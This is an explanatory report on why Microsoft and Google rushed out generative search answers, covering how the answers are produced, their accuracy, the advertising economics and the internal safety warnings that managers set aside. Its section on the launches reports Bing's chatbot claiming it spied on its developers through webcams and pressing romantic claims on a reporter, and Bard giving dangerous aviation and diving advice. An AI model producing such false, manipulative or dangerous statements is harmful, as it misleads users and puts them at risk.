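# Why search engines adopted AI-generated answers so quickly, and what it cost in accuracy

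## What is a generative search answer?

A generative answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a search query, usually with links to web pages. It appears on the results page, most often above the list of links. Microsoft brought generative answers to its search engine Bing in February 2023. Google began a trial three months later and by 2026 was showing them to billions of people. The companies moved this quickly even though language models were known to sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones. Where that weakness matters depends on how a generative answer is produced, and most of that process is ordinary search.

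### From ranked pages to written answers

For most of their history, search engines mainly found pages and put them in order. Google divides this work into three stages. Automated programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and download what they find. Google then analyses the text and images, groups pages with similar content, picks one page to represent each group and stores the results in an index, a very large database. When someone types a query, the software searches the index for matching pages and sorts them by estimated relevance and quality. The estimate uses hundreds of factors, including the user's location, language and device, so a search for bicycle repair shops gives different results in Paris and Hong Kong.

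Search engines rank pages rather than the individual statements on them. They mainly use signals about each page, although Google also uses some about whole sites. A page can rank first because it fits the query and comes from a respected site, and still contain a mistake. When search engines only listed pages, the mistake clearly came from the page, and readers had other links to compare it with.

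Search engines had long answered a few kinds of query themselves, such as sums, weather forecasts and dictionary definitions. In 2012 Google added fact panels, which draw on its Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things and the relations between them. Featured snippets, which became common around 2014, are passages copied word for word from a single web page and shown above the links, so they can answer descriptive questions that no database entry covers. A snippet can be wrong, but the reader can see which page it came from.

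In the summaries that arrived in 2023, a language model writes new sentences, often drawing on several pages. The user is usually the first person to read those sentences. The main products appeared within about two years.

| Date | Product | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Bing Chat (Microsoft) | Chat version of Bing; Microsoft later renamed it Copilot |
| March 2023 | Bard (Google) | Chatbot separate from the results page; now the Gemini app |
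| May 2023 | Search Generative Experience, or SGE (Google) | Opt-in trial of generative answers on the results page |
| May 2024 | AI Overviews (Google) | SGE's successor on the ordinary results page; United States first, more than 200 countries and territories by May 2025 |
| March 2025 | AI Mode (Google) | Separate conversational search page; open to all US users from May 2025 |

Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which set the remedies for Google's illegal monopoly in search, uses the February date. It also describes Copilot Answers, Microsoft's counterpart to AI Overviews, which summarises the results on Bing's own results page.

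Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026 and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. These are Google's own counts, and because AI Overviews appear without anyone asking for them, the larger figure measures exposure more than preference. In July, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had recently combined the two products into a single search experience. By November, Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, described both as merging with traditional search into one product. The separate names are still useful because researchers have mostly studied the products one at a time.

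### One query, step by step

In its guide for website owners, Google uses the example of someone who types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". This query can illustrate the steps between typing a search and getting an answer.

Google's software first determines whether to show an AI Overview. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, testified that one appears when Google thinks it offers "both high quality information and a net add to the page". The decision depends partly on signals from the search results, so at least some retrieval must happen beforehand. Google has told website owners that AI Overviews have to add something to classic search, so they often do not appear. It does not publish the thresholds for this decision.

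Outsiders can only measure the trigger rate, the share of queries for which a search engine shows a generative answer. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026 and received an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. The trigger rate was 64.7% for questions and 9.5% for all other queries, and it reached 84.3% for queries that began with "how". Longer queries also triggered AI Overviews more often than short ones. The lawn query begins with "how" and has nine words, so it would very probably produce an answer.

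The overall figure of 13.7% may not apply to searches in general, because trending queries are not representative of what people search for. About half of these concerned sport, and all were sent from a single location in the United States. The differences between topics may be more informative. AI Overviews appeared for 7.5% of politics queries and 46.1% of hobbies and leisure queries. Google says it limits AI Overviews on sensitive topics, which is consistent with the low rate for politics, but the rate for health queries was 26.6%, well above the average.

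The next step is retrieval, which is needed because of how language models work. A model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short word or a piece of one, from patterns in its training data. Those patterns don't include events after training ends, and retraining takes weeks or months. The training data also contains little about obscure subjects. The model still produces a likely-looking sentence, which can be a hallucination, meaning a plausible statement with no basis in fact or in the model's sources.

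The usual remedy is grounding, which means giving a language model retrieved documents to base its answer on. For the lawn query, the model generates several related searches that run at the same time, a technique Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, these might include searches for the most effective herbicides, for ways to prevent weeds, and for "remove weeds without chemicals". The searches use Google's ordinary index and ranking systems, although Google grounds its Gemini models with FastSearch, a faster but rougher form of ranking. Google says it requires sources to be more reliable for queries about health or money.

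At this point, Google can use only pages that are in its index and eligible for a snippet. Its guide now also requires that the site be included in generative features through Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. Xu and colleagues note that in the spring of 2026, owners could keep their pages out of AI Overviews only with controls that also affected the pages' place in ordinary search.

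The model then receives the query together with material from the retrieved pages and composes a reply, still one token at a time. For the lawn, it might take a herbicide from one page and a mowing height from another and combine them in a paragraph that appears on neither. Grounding steers the model towards the retrieved text, but the model can still omit a qualification or add a detail from its training data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that grounding reduces hallucinations and brings in recent information, but the earlier research that Xu and colleagues review found both hallucinations and faulty citations in systems with grounding.

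The final part of a generative search answer is its links. In guidance from 2025, Google wrote that its models find further supporting pages while the answer is being generated, so a link beside a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence came from that page. Xu and colleagues counted a median of eight links per AI Overview, and 29.8% of the cited domains were absent from the first page of ordinary results for the same query. They read this as a sign that AI Overviews select sources by their own mechanism. Query fan-out alone could account for some of the gap, since a page that ranks well for "remove weeds without chemicals" may rank poorly for the question the user typed.

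The placement of links has changed repeatedly. Search Engine Land's *Generative Engine Optimization (GEO)* reported that Google added links within the text of SGE's answers only after the trial had begun. Users could click small arrows to see the pages for that part of the answer. In May 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced further changes to the display.

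Microsoft's system is broadly similar. A Microsoft witness told the court that the company's chatbot writes a query, sends it to Bing and reads the results, much as a person would. Another said that Copilot relies heavily on how Bing ranks those results. In both companies' products, then, poor search results lead to a poor answer, no matter how capable the model is.

### What changes for the reader

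A list of links leaves the reader to choose which pages to open and which to believe, though ranking influences the choice. Someone with a weedy lawn can see that one result comes from a university and another from a herbicide manufacturer, and can trust the second less. A generative answer may combine advice from both in one paragraph, in the same tone. It still includes links, but the search engine selects and weighs the sources before the reader sees the answer.

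Disagreement between sources is especially easy to lose in a generated answer. One AI Overview collected by Xu and colleagues described *Good Grief* as Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a film director. It cited a page from The Hollywood Reporter that gave the year as 2023 and one from Netflix that gave 2024. Anyone who opened both pages would have noticed the conflict, but the answer gave only 2024 and didn't indicate any doubt.

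People choose to open a chatbot, but an AI Overview appears unrequested during a routine search, and Xu and colleagues suggest that many readers may not realise that a machine wrote it. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says that users cannot turn the feature off, though after each search they can apply a filter that leaves only web links. The same page warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises readers to check important information by following the links and looking at other results. That advice does nothing in a zero-click search, one that ends without the user opening any result. Many such searches are harmless, because the answer was right or the question trivial, but the reader cannot tell from the answer alone which ones those are.

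### True claims and supported claims

A claim is supported if the pages cited for it back it up. Following the links may not settle whether a claim is true, because a supported claim can be false and a true claim can be unsupported.

If the lawn answer says that crabgrass dies in a hard frost but links to a page about mowing heights that never mentions frost, the claim is true but the source doesn't support it. A source can also support a false claim. For example, the answer might recommend table salt as a weedkiller that leaves grass unharmed and link to a gardening blog that says so, although salt kills grass too. In May 2024, an AI Overview made a similar error when it advised people to eat rocks, based on an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

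Researchers can check whether a claim is supported using only the cited pages. Checking whether it is true is much harder to automate, because they need a reliable answer from somewhere else, such as an expert's judgement or a set of questions with known answers. Xu and colleagues tested support by using a language model to break 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compare each claim with the text of the pages its Overview cited. One claim, that tickets for the 2026 Coachella music festival were available on the ticketing site AXS, failed because none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. The test was not designed to find out whether AXS was in fact selling tickets.

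The share of unsupported claims is therefore not an error rate, although news reports and even researchers can confuse the two. Well-supported answers can also be bad if the cited pages are bad. The word "hallucination" adds to the confusion. The salt advice is based on the cited blog, so it is not a hallucination in the sense used here; the fault lay in the choice of page. The crabgrass claim links to a page about mowing, so the fault there lies in the writing or the linking.

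## Why did chatbots put search companies under pressure to move fast?

Search engines make most of their money from adverts on the results page. A chatbot can answer a question without showing that page or its adverts. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, search companies had to consider that people might stop typing questions into search boxes. Later sworn testimony suggests that the danger to Google was less immediate than it looked.

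### How adverts pay for search

Advertisers bid to appear beside particular searches, and an automatic auction picks the adverts each time someone types a query. A herbicide maker might bid for searches about weedy lawns. It normally pays only when someone clicks its advert. Alphabet, Google's parent company, calculates the average price by dividing its revenue from clicks by the number of paid clicks, as Rijo reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) from the company's quarterly filing. Revenue from search adverts is therefore roughly the product of three quantities:

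revenue = queries × paid clicks per query × average price per click

Google loses searches when people take their questions to ChatGPT. It can keep those searches by writing answers itself, but users then have less reason to click on anything, including adverts. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people search for help with a lawn, 30 of them click an advert and each click costs the advertiser $2. Google earns $60. If a written answer satisfies some of those people and only 24 click, Google earns $48 and would need 250 more searches at that rate to make up the difference. Google might still accept the smaller sum, because a search that moves to ChatGPT earns it nothing.

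The damage also depends on which queries move to chatbots. Many advertisers will pay to reach someone choosing a lawnmower, but few care about someone looking up the date of a battle. Google could therefore lose many factual questions without much immediate effect on its revenue, but losing shopping queries would cost it far more.

Google had a lot of this revenue to protect. Alphabet's annual report for 2022 put "Google Search & other" at $162.5 billion, or 57% of the company's revenue. That figure includes adverts on some other Google services, such as Gmail and Maps. Axios' *Amid AI spending surge, Alphabet delivers on core products* (2024) reported search revenue of $49.4 billion for the third quarter of 2024, still 56% of the total, and noted that investors were watching the core business as closely as the AI spending it funded.

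### Challenger and incumbent

Microsoft's Bing had just over 3% of the search market in early 2023 and Google had almost 93%, according to estimates from the web analytics firm Statcounter in Windows Central's *Microsoft doesn't need to catch up to Google*. Bing did better on desktop computers in the United States, where Microsoft had a little under 10% and Google had 84%, according to Fortune (2023).

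On 7 February 2023, the day Microsoft announced the new Bing, its finance executives told investors that each additional percentage point of the search advertising market was worth about $2 billion a year in revenue. According to the transcript of Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), companies had spent more than $500 billion on digital advertising in 2022. About 40% of that went on search, so the search advertising market was worth at least $200 billion.

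Microsoft's entire advertising business, including LinkedIn, brought in nearly $18 billion a year, so one more point of search market share, worth $2 billion, would have increased that revenue by about 11%. If the point had come from Google, it would have cost Google a little over 1% of its 2022 search revenue. A shift of nine points would have doubled Microsoft's advertising revenue and still left Google far ahead. Microsoft presented the $2 billion to investors on launch day as an opportunity, without accounting for costs.

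On the call, a Morgan Stanley analyst raised those costs, noting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of a couple of cents per query and that people made 10 billion searches a day. At two cents each, answering all of them with a chatbot would have cost $200 million a day, or $73 billion a year. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, replied that the cost would fall with scale and that every new user would add to gross profit even at the current cost. She could say this because most of the usage Microsoft hoped for would be new to it. Google already handled most of the world's searches, so much of its expense would have come from queries it was already answering cheaply and profitably.

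Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the same comparison to the *Financial Times* that month. He argued that profit from search was extra money for Microsoft, whereas Google had to defend all of its own.

Microsoft hadn't settled how the new product would make money. Its executives expected chat to carry fewer adverts, each worth more because the conversation would reveal what the user wanted. They were therefore counting on more queries and a higher price per click to outweigh a fall in clicks per query. Yusuf Mehdi, a senior Microsoft executive, told Fortune that the advertising model would change and that "we're going to figure all that out". Hood said on the investor call that adoption mattered most, and that its small share let the company keep experimenting and learning with its users.

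Google also had its reputation to consider. People relied on it to find correct information, and an error in its answers would reach far more people than the same error on Bing. In December 2022 CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, had told staff that the company needed to move more conservatively than a startup because of the risk to its reputation. But if Google waited, users might come to expect written answers and find them elsewhere first. Microsoft had the same technical problem with false statements, but it had less to lose from them and more to gain from being early.

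### Phone makers, investors and new rivals

Google's position depended on default settings as well as users' preferences. For years it had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks billions of dollars to make it the default search engine, the one a device uses unless its owner changes the setting. A partner that switched to another search engine could redirect a very large number of queries at once.

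In April 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Samsung was considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones. According to the newspaper, internal messages showed that Google employees had panicked, and about $3 billion of annual revenue was at stake. That was under 2% of Google's search revenue, but other partners might have followed. A month later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Samsung had suspended its review and would not switch soon. Even so, the episode shows that Bing, with about 3% of the market, could give a phone maker a reason to reconsider its default, or at least something to bargain with.

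Investors could react within hours to signs that Google might be losing ground in AI. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day in February 2023, after an error appeared in a demonstration of Bard. In May 2025 its shares fell by about 7% in a day when Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had declined for the first time in 22 years. Google responded that total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices. It is unclear from these falls how much weight Google's managers gave to the share price when they chose launch dates.

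Investors were also funding Google's competitors. In the U.S. government's antitrust case against Google, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by the first trial in 2023. The valuation of Perplexity, an American startup that offers AI-generated answers, rose from $1 billion in the spring of 2024 to $9 billion that December. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had announced a further $40 billion of funding at a valuation of $300 billion.

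The new companies also began to reach people through the same devices as Google. Apple started building ChatGPT into its products in December 2024. Motorola agreed to preload Perplexity's app on new phones, but not on the home screen, and owners could not open it with a spoken "wake word" as they could Google's assistant. OpenAI had asked Google for search results to ground ChatGPT's answers, but Google declined.

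When Google began its trial of generative answers in May 2023, it was responding mainly to Bing and to what ChatGPT might become, because few people yet had a chatbot that could do a search engine's job. Perplexity was still tiny then. Paying users could browse the web through ChatGPT in 2023, but OpenAI didn't give it a full search feature until October 2024, five months after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States.

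### What witnesses told the court

The best evidence on how far chatbots competed with search comes from the U.S. antitrust case against Google, because executives from Google, OpenAI, Apple, Microsoft and Perplexity testified under oath. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Google in 2024 and decided on the remedies in September 2025. No witness at the liability trial in autumn 2023 testified that generative AI posed a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing in April 2025 presented it as an emerging competitive threat.

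That earlier silence weakens the view that Google was already in serious danger in 2023. A company on trial for monopoly benefits from showing that it has strong new competitors, and by then Bing Chat had been public for more than six months. Nadella, who testified in October 2023, played down his enthusiasm at the launch as the exuberance of someone with a 3% share who hoped for 3.5%. Google could still have had good reason to worry about what chatbots would do in a few years, but that worry would not be evidence of a threat at the time.

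By 2025, witnesses Nick Turley of OpenAI and Elizabeth Reid of Google had both described search engines and chatbots as a Venn diagram, with some shared uses and some separate ones. People could ask either one the same factual question. They chose chatbots for homework help, brainstorming, companionship, writing code and making images, but still used search engines to reach particular websites. Such queries make up nearly 12% of Google's total, and Perplexity's witness said they were not a core use of its product.

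Inside the area of overlap, ChatGPT was well ahead of Google's own chatbot. The court's opinion includes Google's estimates of the number of queries each chatbot received per day in March 2025:

| Chatbot | Queries per day |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 1.2 billion |
| Meta AI | over 200 million |
| Gemini app (Google) | about 140 million |
| Grok (xAI) | 75 million |
| DeepSeek | 50 million |
| Perplexity | 30 million |

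ChatGPT received between eight and nine times as many queries as Gemini. But a chatbot query does not necessarily replace a search, since it may be a request to rewrite an email. Google monitors the loss of searches to chatbots, which it calls cannibalisation. Sissie Hsiao, who had run the Gemini app, testified that Gemini was not diverting queries from Google Search to a significant degree. OpenAI acknowledged in its documents that people did not yet use ChatGPT for the full range of their search needs.

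Commercial queries, which earn search companies their money, had barely shifted to chatbots, but witnesses expected this to change. Pichai told the court that commercial queries were not fundamentally different from others, and mentioned the shopping feature that OpenAI had just added to ChatGPT. Cue said that chatbot companies would go after shopping because of the financial opportunity.

The court concluded that generative AI "may be having some impact" on the use of search engines but had not removed the need for them. No rival had taken market share from Google. Google's own generative answers may have strengthened its position, since the company reported that queries rose after it launched AI Overviews.

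Much of this testimony came from people with a stake in the outcome. Google argued that generative AI was so competitive that the court should do little more than ban exclusive contracts, and that anything further would handicap it unfairly. That argument was more persuasive if its rivals looked strong. Apple also stood to lose if the court banned the large payments it received from Google for the default position in Safari. The government also had reason to emphasise chatbots, because it wanted remedies that would stop Google from extending its dominance to them. The testimony is therefore more reliable where witnesses conceded something unhelpful to their side, such as Hsiao's statement that Gemini was taking few queries from search. This suggests that chatbots were competing with Google for some kinds of question, but had caused it little measurable loss as late as the spring of 2025.

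### Stated motives and inferred ones

Microsoft's executives gave investors commercial reasons for adopting generative answers. They said the answers would attract users and advertisers, put a monetary value on each point of market share, and described rapid release as an advantage of being small. These statements don't show that they knowingly accepted a higher rate of errors to get the product out, and Hood also spoke on the same call of the company's commitment to responsible AI. Microsoft might have tested for longer if it had had a larger share to protect, but this is an inference.

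Documents and testimony cited by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia show that Google was planning for the effect of chatbots on its advertising. In an internal presentation, Google said that "the Search landscape is changing", listed chatbots among the new ways people look for information, and concluded that it had to create new routes into its search engine to keep it growing. Hsiao testified that Google wanted the Gemini app, which at the time carried no adverts, to pass commercial queries to Google Search, where it could earn money from them.

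Much less evidence connects those plans to a particular launch date. Google also justified AI Overviews by saying that people who used them searched more and were more satisfied. It had been adding AI to its search engine for over a decade, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Google would probably have introduced some kind of generative answer without ChatGPT. Competition most plausibly affected the timing, and perhaps how much uncertainty managers would tolerate at launch. The sequence of events supports this. Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared and soon after declaring an internal "code red".

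### Pressure in the other direction

Three years later, in early December 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* and The Information, a technology news site, reported that Altman had declared an emergency at OpenAI too, announcing a "code red" in a memo to staff. He wanted them to concentrate on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, and on the range of questions it could answer. Other projects would have to wait, including advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

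Two weeks earlier Google had released Gemini 3, a model that outperformed OpenAI's on many standard tests. Google reported 650 million monthly users of its Gemini app in October, up from 450 million in July, while OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. By postponing advertising, Altman put off a source of income to keep users, much as Google had risked clicks on its adverts to keep queries. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026.

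Google's search revenue kept growing in the meantime. Its growth rate rose from 17% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, to 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Pichai's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), and returned to 17% in the second quarter. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) put third-quarter search revenue at $63.35 billion, up 12% from a year earlier and about 28% from the same quarter of 2024. Pichai said that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years and that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users.

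Google had kept its users, but its revenue growth was slowing. An analyst asked Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, why growth was slowing when people were searching more. He said one reason was that AI Mode makes less money than traditional search, according to Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026), which summarised reporting by the newsletter Platformer. Schindler had previously told investors that AI Overviews earned about as much as ordinary results. The difference is plausible because an AI Overview appears on a page with room for adverts, whereas AI Mode replaces that page with a conversation.

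The filing that Rijo examined shows that the slowdown was in clicks rather than prices. Paid clicks grew by 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, while the average price per click rose by 4% in both periods. Growth in queries was speeding up while growth in ad clicks was slowing, which is what the advertising formula would predict if more written answers left people with less reason to click. The match is imperfect, because the count of clicks includes Gmail, Maps and Google Play, and Google does not publish the number of queries.

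Some commentators saw a more serious decline. Landymore (2026), in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, wrote that fewer users were seeing and clicking adverts, and relayed a *New York Times* report that search advertising had fallen below half of Alphabet's quarterly revenue for the first time. However, paid clicks were still rising in total, and search's share fell below half because revenue from Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, had doubled to $30.71 billion. If Cloud revenue had stayed at its level of a year earlier, search would have made up about 57% of the total, slightly more than its share a year earlier. Landymore also cited a marketer who had cut one client's monthly spending on Google search adverts from $2,000 to $500 because AI took up so much of the page. A single account cannot show how common such cuts are, but it illustrates how a loss of clicks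 could lead advertisers to reduce their budgets.

Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6% the day after it published these results, erasing about $500 billion of market value. Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) described this as the company's largest one-day fall since it went public 22 years earlier, and pointed to disappointing advertising sales and revenue. Newsroom America attributed the fall mostly to the cost of AI. Alphabet planned to spend up to $205 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, and it was spending more than it brought in. Investors had sold its shares in early 2023 when Google appeared to be falling behind in AI, but by October 2026 they were worried about how much it was spending to keep up.

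## How were the launches decided, and which warnings were set aside?

Google had chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but mostly kept them in-house. It announced one, Meena, in 2020 and then judged it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a *New York Times* article that also ran in Communications Today. From August 2022 the public could try a limited version of a later chatbot, LaMDA, in Google's AI Test Kitchen app. Some employees had spent years sending memos that proposed adding chat to the search engine. They also understood why Google hesitated, according to *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a *Washington Post* report that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Chatbots made factual errors, a single answer left less room for adverts, and Google might be liable if an answer it generated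 was harmful or plagiarised.

People who have worked at Google disagree about how much of this caution was about safety. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company pushed her out in December 2020, told the *Washington Post* that Google had lacked a business reason strong enough to risk its reputation. Pichai's explanation is more technical. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* reports that he said in October 2025 that Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues" when ChatGPT appeared, and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later anyway. He was describing his own decision three years later, so his estimate of the delay deserves some caution. On either account, ChatGPT made it riskier for Google to wait but did not make Google's own chatbot more reliable.

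### The "code red" and the "green lane"

Within nine days of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, Pichai had decided to prepare a group of AI products immediately, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who were due to discuss the safety of Google's products. Walker's staff had spent weeks preparing for the council's meeting, but on a Friday afternoon he told them that the agenda had changed and they would spend the next few days making new slides.

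Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting and later described it to her staff. In a recording that the *New York Times* reviewed, she recalled Walker telling the executives that AI was "the company priority" and asking, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She said some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

Later that month Grant and Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Google's management had declared a "code red". Pichai had redirected numerous groups, and people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments were now to help build and release AI products by the company's conference in May. In a podcast interview the following March, Pichai denied having issued a code red himself, though he said others might have sent emails saying there was one. But he confirmed that he was urging teams to move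 quickly, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search*.

In January 2023 the *New York Times* described a slide presentation on how Google would speed up its releases. Under an initiative called the "Green Lane", Google pushed the employees who check that its technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. Product teams would do some reviews of their own work, and Google would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take, according to the passage quoted in *NYT: Google will "recalibrate" the risk of releasing AI due to competition with OpenAI*.

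At least in the slides, Google intended to be stricter about search than about its other AI products. According to the version of the article in the Deccan Herald, Google planned to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features that year, and its priorities for the demonstration were getting facts right, ensuring safety and removing misinformation. For other products, it would try to curb misinformation and hate speech rather than prevent them. The slides also listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's primary risks.

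Gennai was also preparing her group for compromises. Google scores its products on several measures before releasing them. At a meeting in December, she said that child safety still required a score of 100%, but that on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent". *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation that also ran in Insurance Journal, reported the remark, drawing on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. The remark is direct evidence that Google would relax at least one threshold to release products sooner. Bloomberg gave no comparable figure for factual accuracy.

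### Two launches in one week

At the end of January 2023, CNBC reported that Google was testing chatbots built on LaMDA and new search page designs that included chat. On 6 February, Pichai announced Bard in a blog post, calling it an "experimental conversational A.I. service", as Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft presented the new Bing the next day. The speed of Microsoft's rollout caught Google off guard, according to Mollman (2023).

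In Google's promotional demonstration, Bard falsely stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had taken one with a different telescope in 2004. After the mistake became public on 8 February, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Tercek remarked in *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics* that Google could have caught the error by searching on Google. Some employees and shareholders called the launch "botched", and some thought that managers had rushed it to match Microsoft's.

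Microsoft's demonstration had errors too. Within a week, the engineer Dmitri Brereton pointed out that Bing had misstated several figures from a quarterly report by the clothing company Gap. Investors did not react as badly as they had to Google's error, and Microsoft's shares had risen 3% on news of Bard's mistake. This is consistent with the two companies having different amounts at stake.

Neither company had yet opened its product to everyone. Microsoft began with what it called a limited preview for selected people in more than 169 countries. After a week, it reported its first findings in *The new Bing & Edge*, including that testers had given a thumbs up to 71% of the answers they rated. That figure measures satisfaction among people keen enough to join a preview, and testers who didn't know the right answer could approve of a wrong one. Microsoft also acknowledged difficulties with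 answers that needed very recent data, such as live sports scores. For factual questions, such as those about numbers in financial reports, it planned to give the model four times as much grounding data, which meant it was still adjusting a basic safeguard against false answers after the launch.

The long conversations attracted more attention. A reporter from The Verge asked the chatbot for gossip about Microsoft, and it replied that it had watched its developers through their webcams. During a conversation about its inner desires, it declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and told him, "You're married, but you love me." *Bing Unbound*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected these exchanges and recorded Microsoft's response.

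Microsoft traced the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions. A chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far. In a long session, the model could mix up which question it was answering, and it tended to reply in the tone of the user's messages. Someone who kept asking strange or hostile questions could therefore get increasingly strange or hostile replies.

About ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. It said the vast majority of people found what they wanted within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It soon raised the session limit to six turns and added settings that let users choose between shorter, more search-focused answers and longer, more creative ones. The cap quickly addressed a fault that developed over many turns, but it could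 not prevent a false answer to the first question.

Microsoft considered this kind of public correction necessary, arguing in its first-week post that developing such a product "can't be done solely in the lab". When it opened the preview more widely in May 2023, Microsoft (2023) again described real-world testing and feedback as critical to its success. The preview revealed problems quickly, and its users had chosen to take part. But Microsoft's staff had raised some of the concerns long before the preview opened.

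### The reviewers who tried to stop Bard

Google asked employees to test Bard before opening it to the public, and some of their comments reached Bloomberg. One worker called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee posted, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or made egregious mistakes on simple factual questions.

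These messages show that the warnings were specific and that many employees could see them. They cannot be used to estimate how often Bard was wrong, because Google had asked its staff to look for faults, and people are more likely to share a screenshot of a disastrous answer than of a dull correct one.

In March, two reviewers from Gennai's group formally recommended blocking Bard's release in a risk evaluation. They believed that Bard generated inaccurate and dangerous statements and was not ready, despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the *New York Times* that Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that she had overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

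Gennai disputed important parts of this account. She told the *New York Times* that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She said the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She also told Bloomberg that the decision had not been hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said it had restricted the release because of these internal debates.

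In both versions, the reviewers objected, Gennai edited their document and Google went ahead. The versions differ on whether her edits weakened the warning. Comparing the drafts would easily settle this, but neither news organisation published them. The two reports may also rely on some of the same anonymous people, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if their sources were separate.

Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive a new product's faults if the company called it an experiment. By Gennai's account, the label also meant that reviewers could list Bard's dangers but had no say in whether to release it. Calling a product an experiment can be a good reason to limit the number of users, as Google did, but it is a weaker reason to leave the people who assessed the risks out of the decision.

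Two Google employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, customer deals and releases at Google Cloud, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics or children. Others said managers had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI products. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it. Some employees also defended Bard, saying the company had checked it sufficiently and that it was safer than competing chatbots.

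*Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023) reports that Pichai warned "things will go wrong" as Bard became available. He also said that Google had chosen to use a lightweight version of LaMDA and hold back its most capable models. This limited some risks, but smaller models are generally less reliable on facts, so the caution may have made Bard's answers less accurate.

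### The objections at Microsoft

Ten months before Google's reviewers objected, Microsoft's ethicists and other employees warned in several documents that the technology behind the company's planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual foundation of modern society. Nadella decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it.

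Some people working on Bing made the narrower argument that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot because chatbots sometimes gave untrue details, a person with direct knowledge of the conversations told the *New York Times*. People involved in the work also said that ethics experts could not find out what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems. Without that information, it is harder to predict which subjects a model will get wrong.

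Meanwhile Microsoft was breaking up one of its largest technology ethics teams, Ethics and Society. In October 2022 it moved most members to other groups. The few who remained attended daily meetings with the Bing team, and after the launch they recorded further concerns that users could become too dependent on the chatbot, that wrong answers could mislead them, and that some would take it for a person because it wrote "I" and used emojis. Microsoft laid off the team in mid-March 2023.

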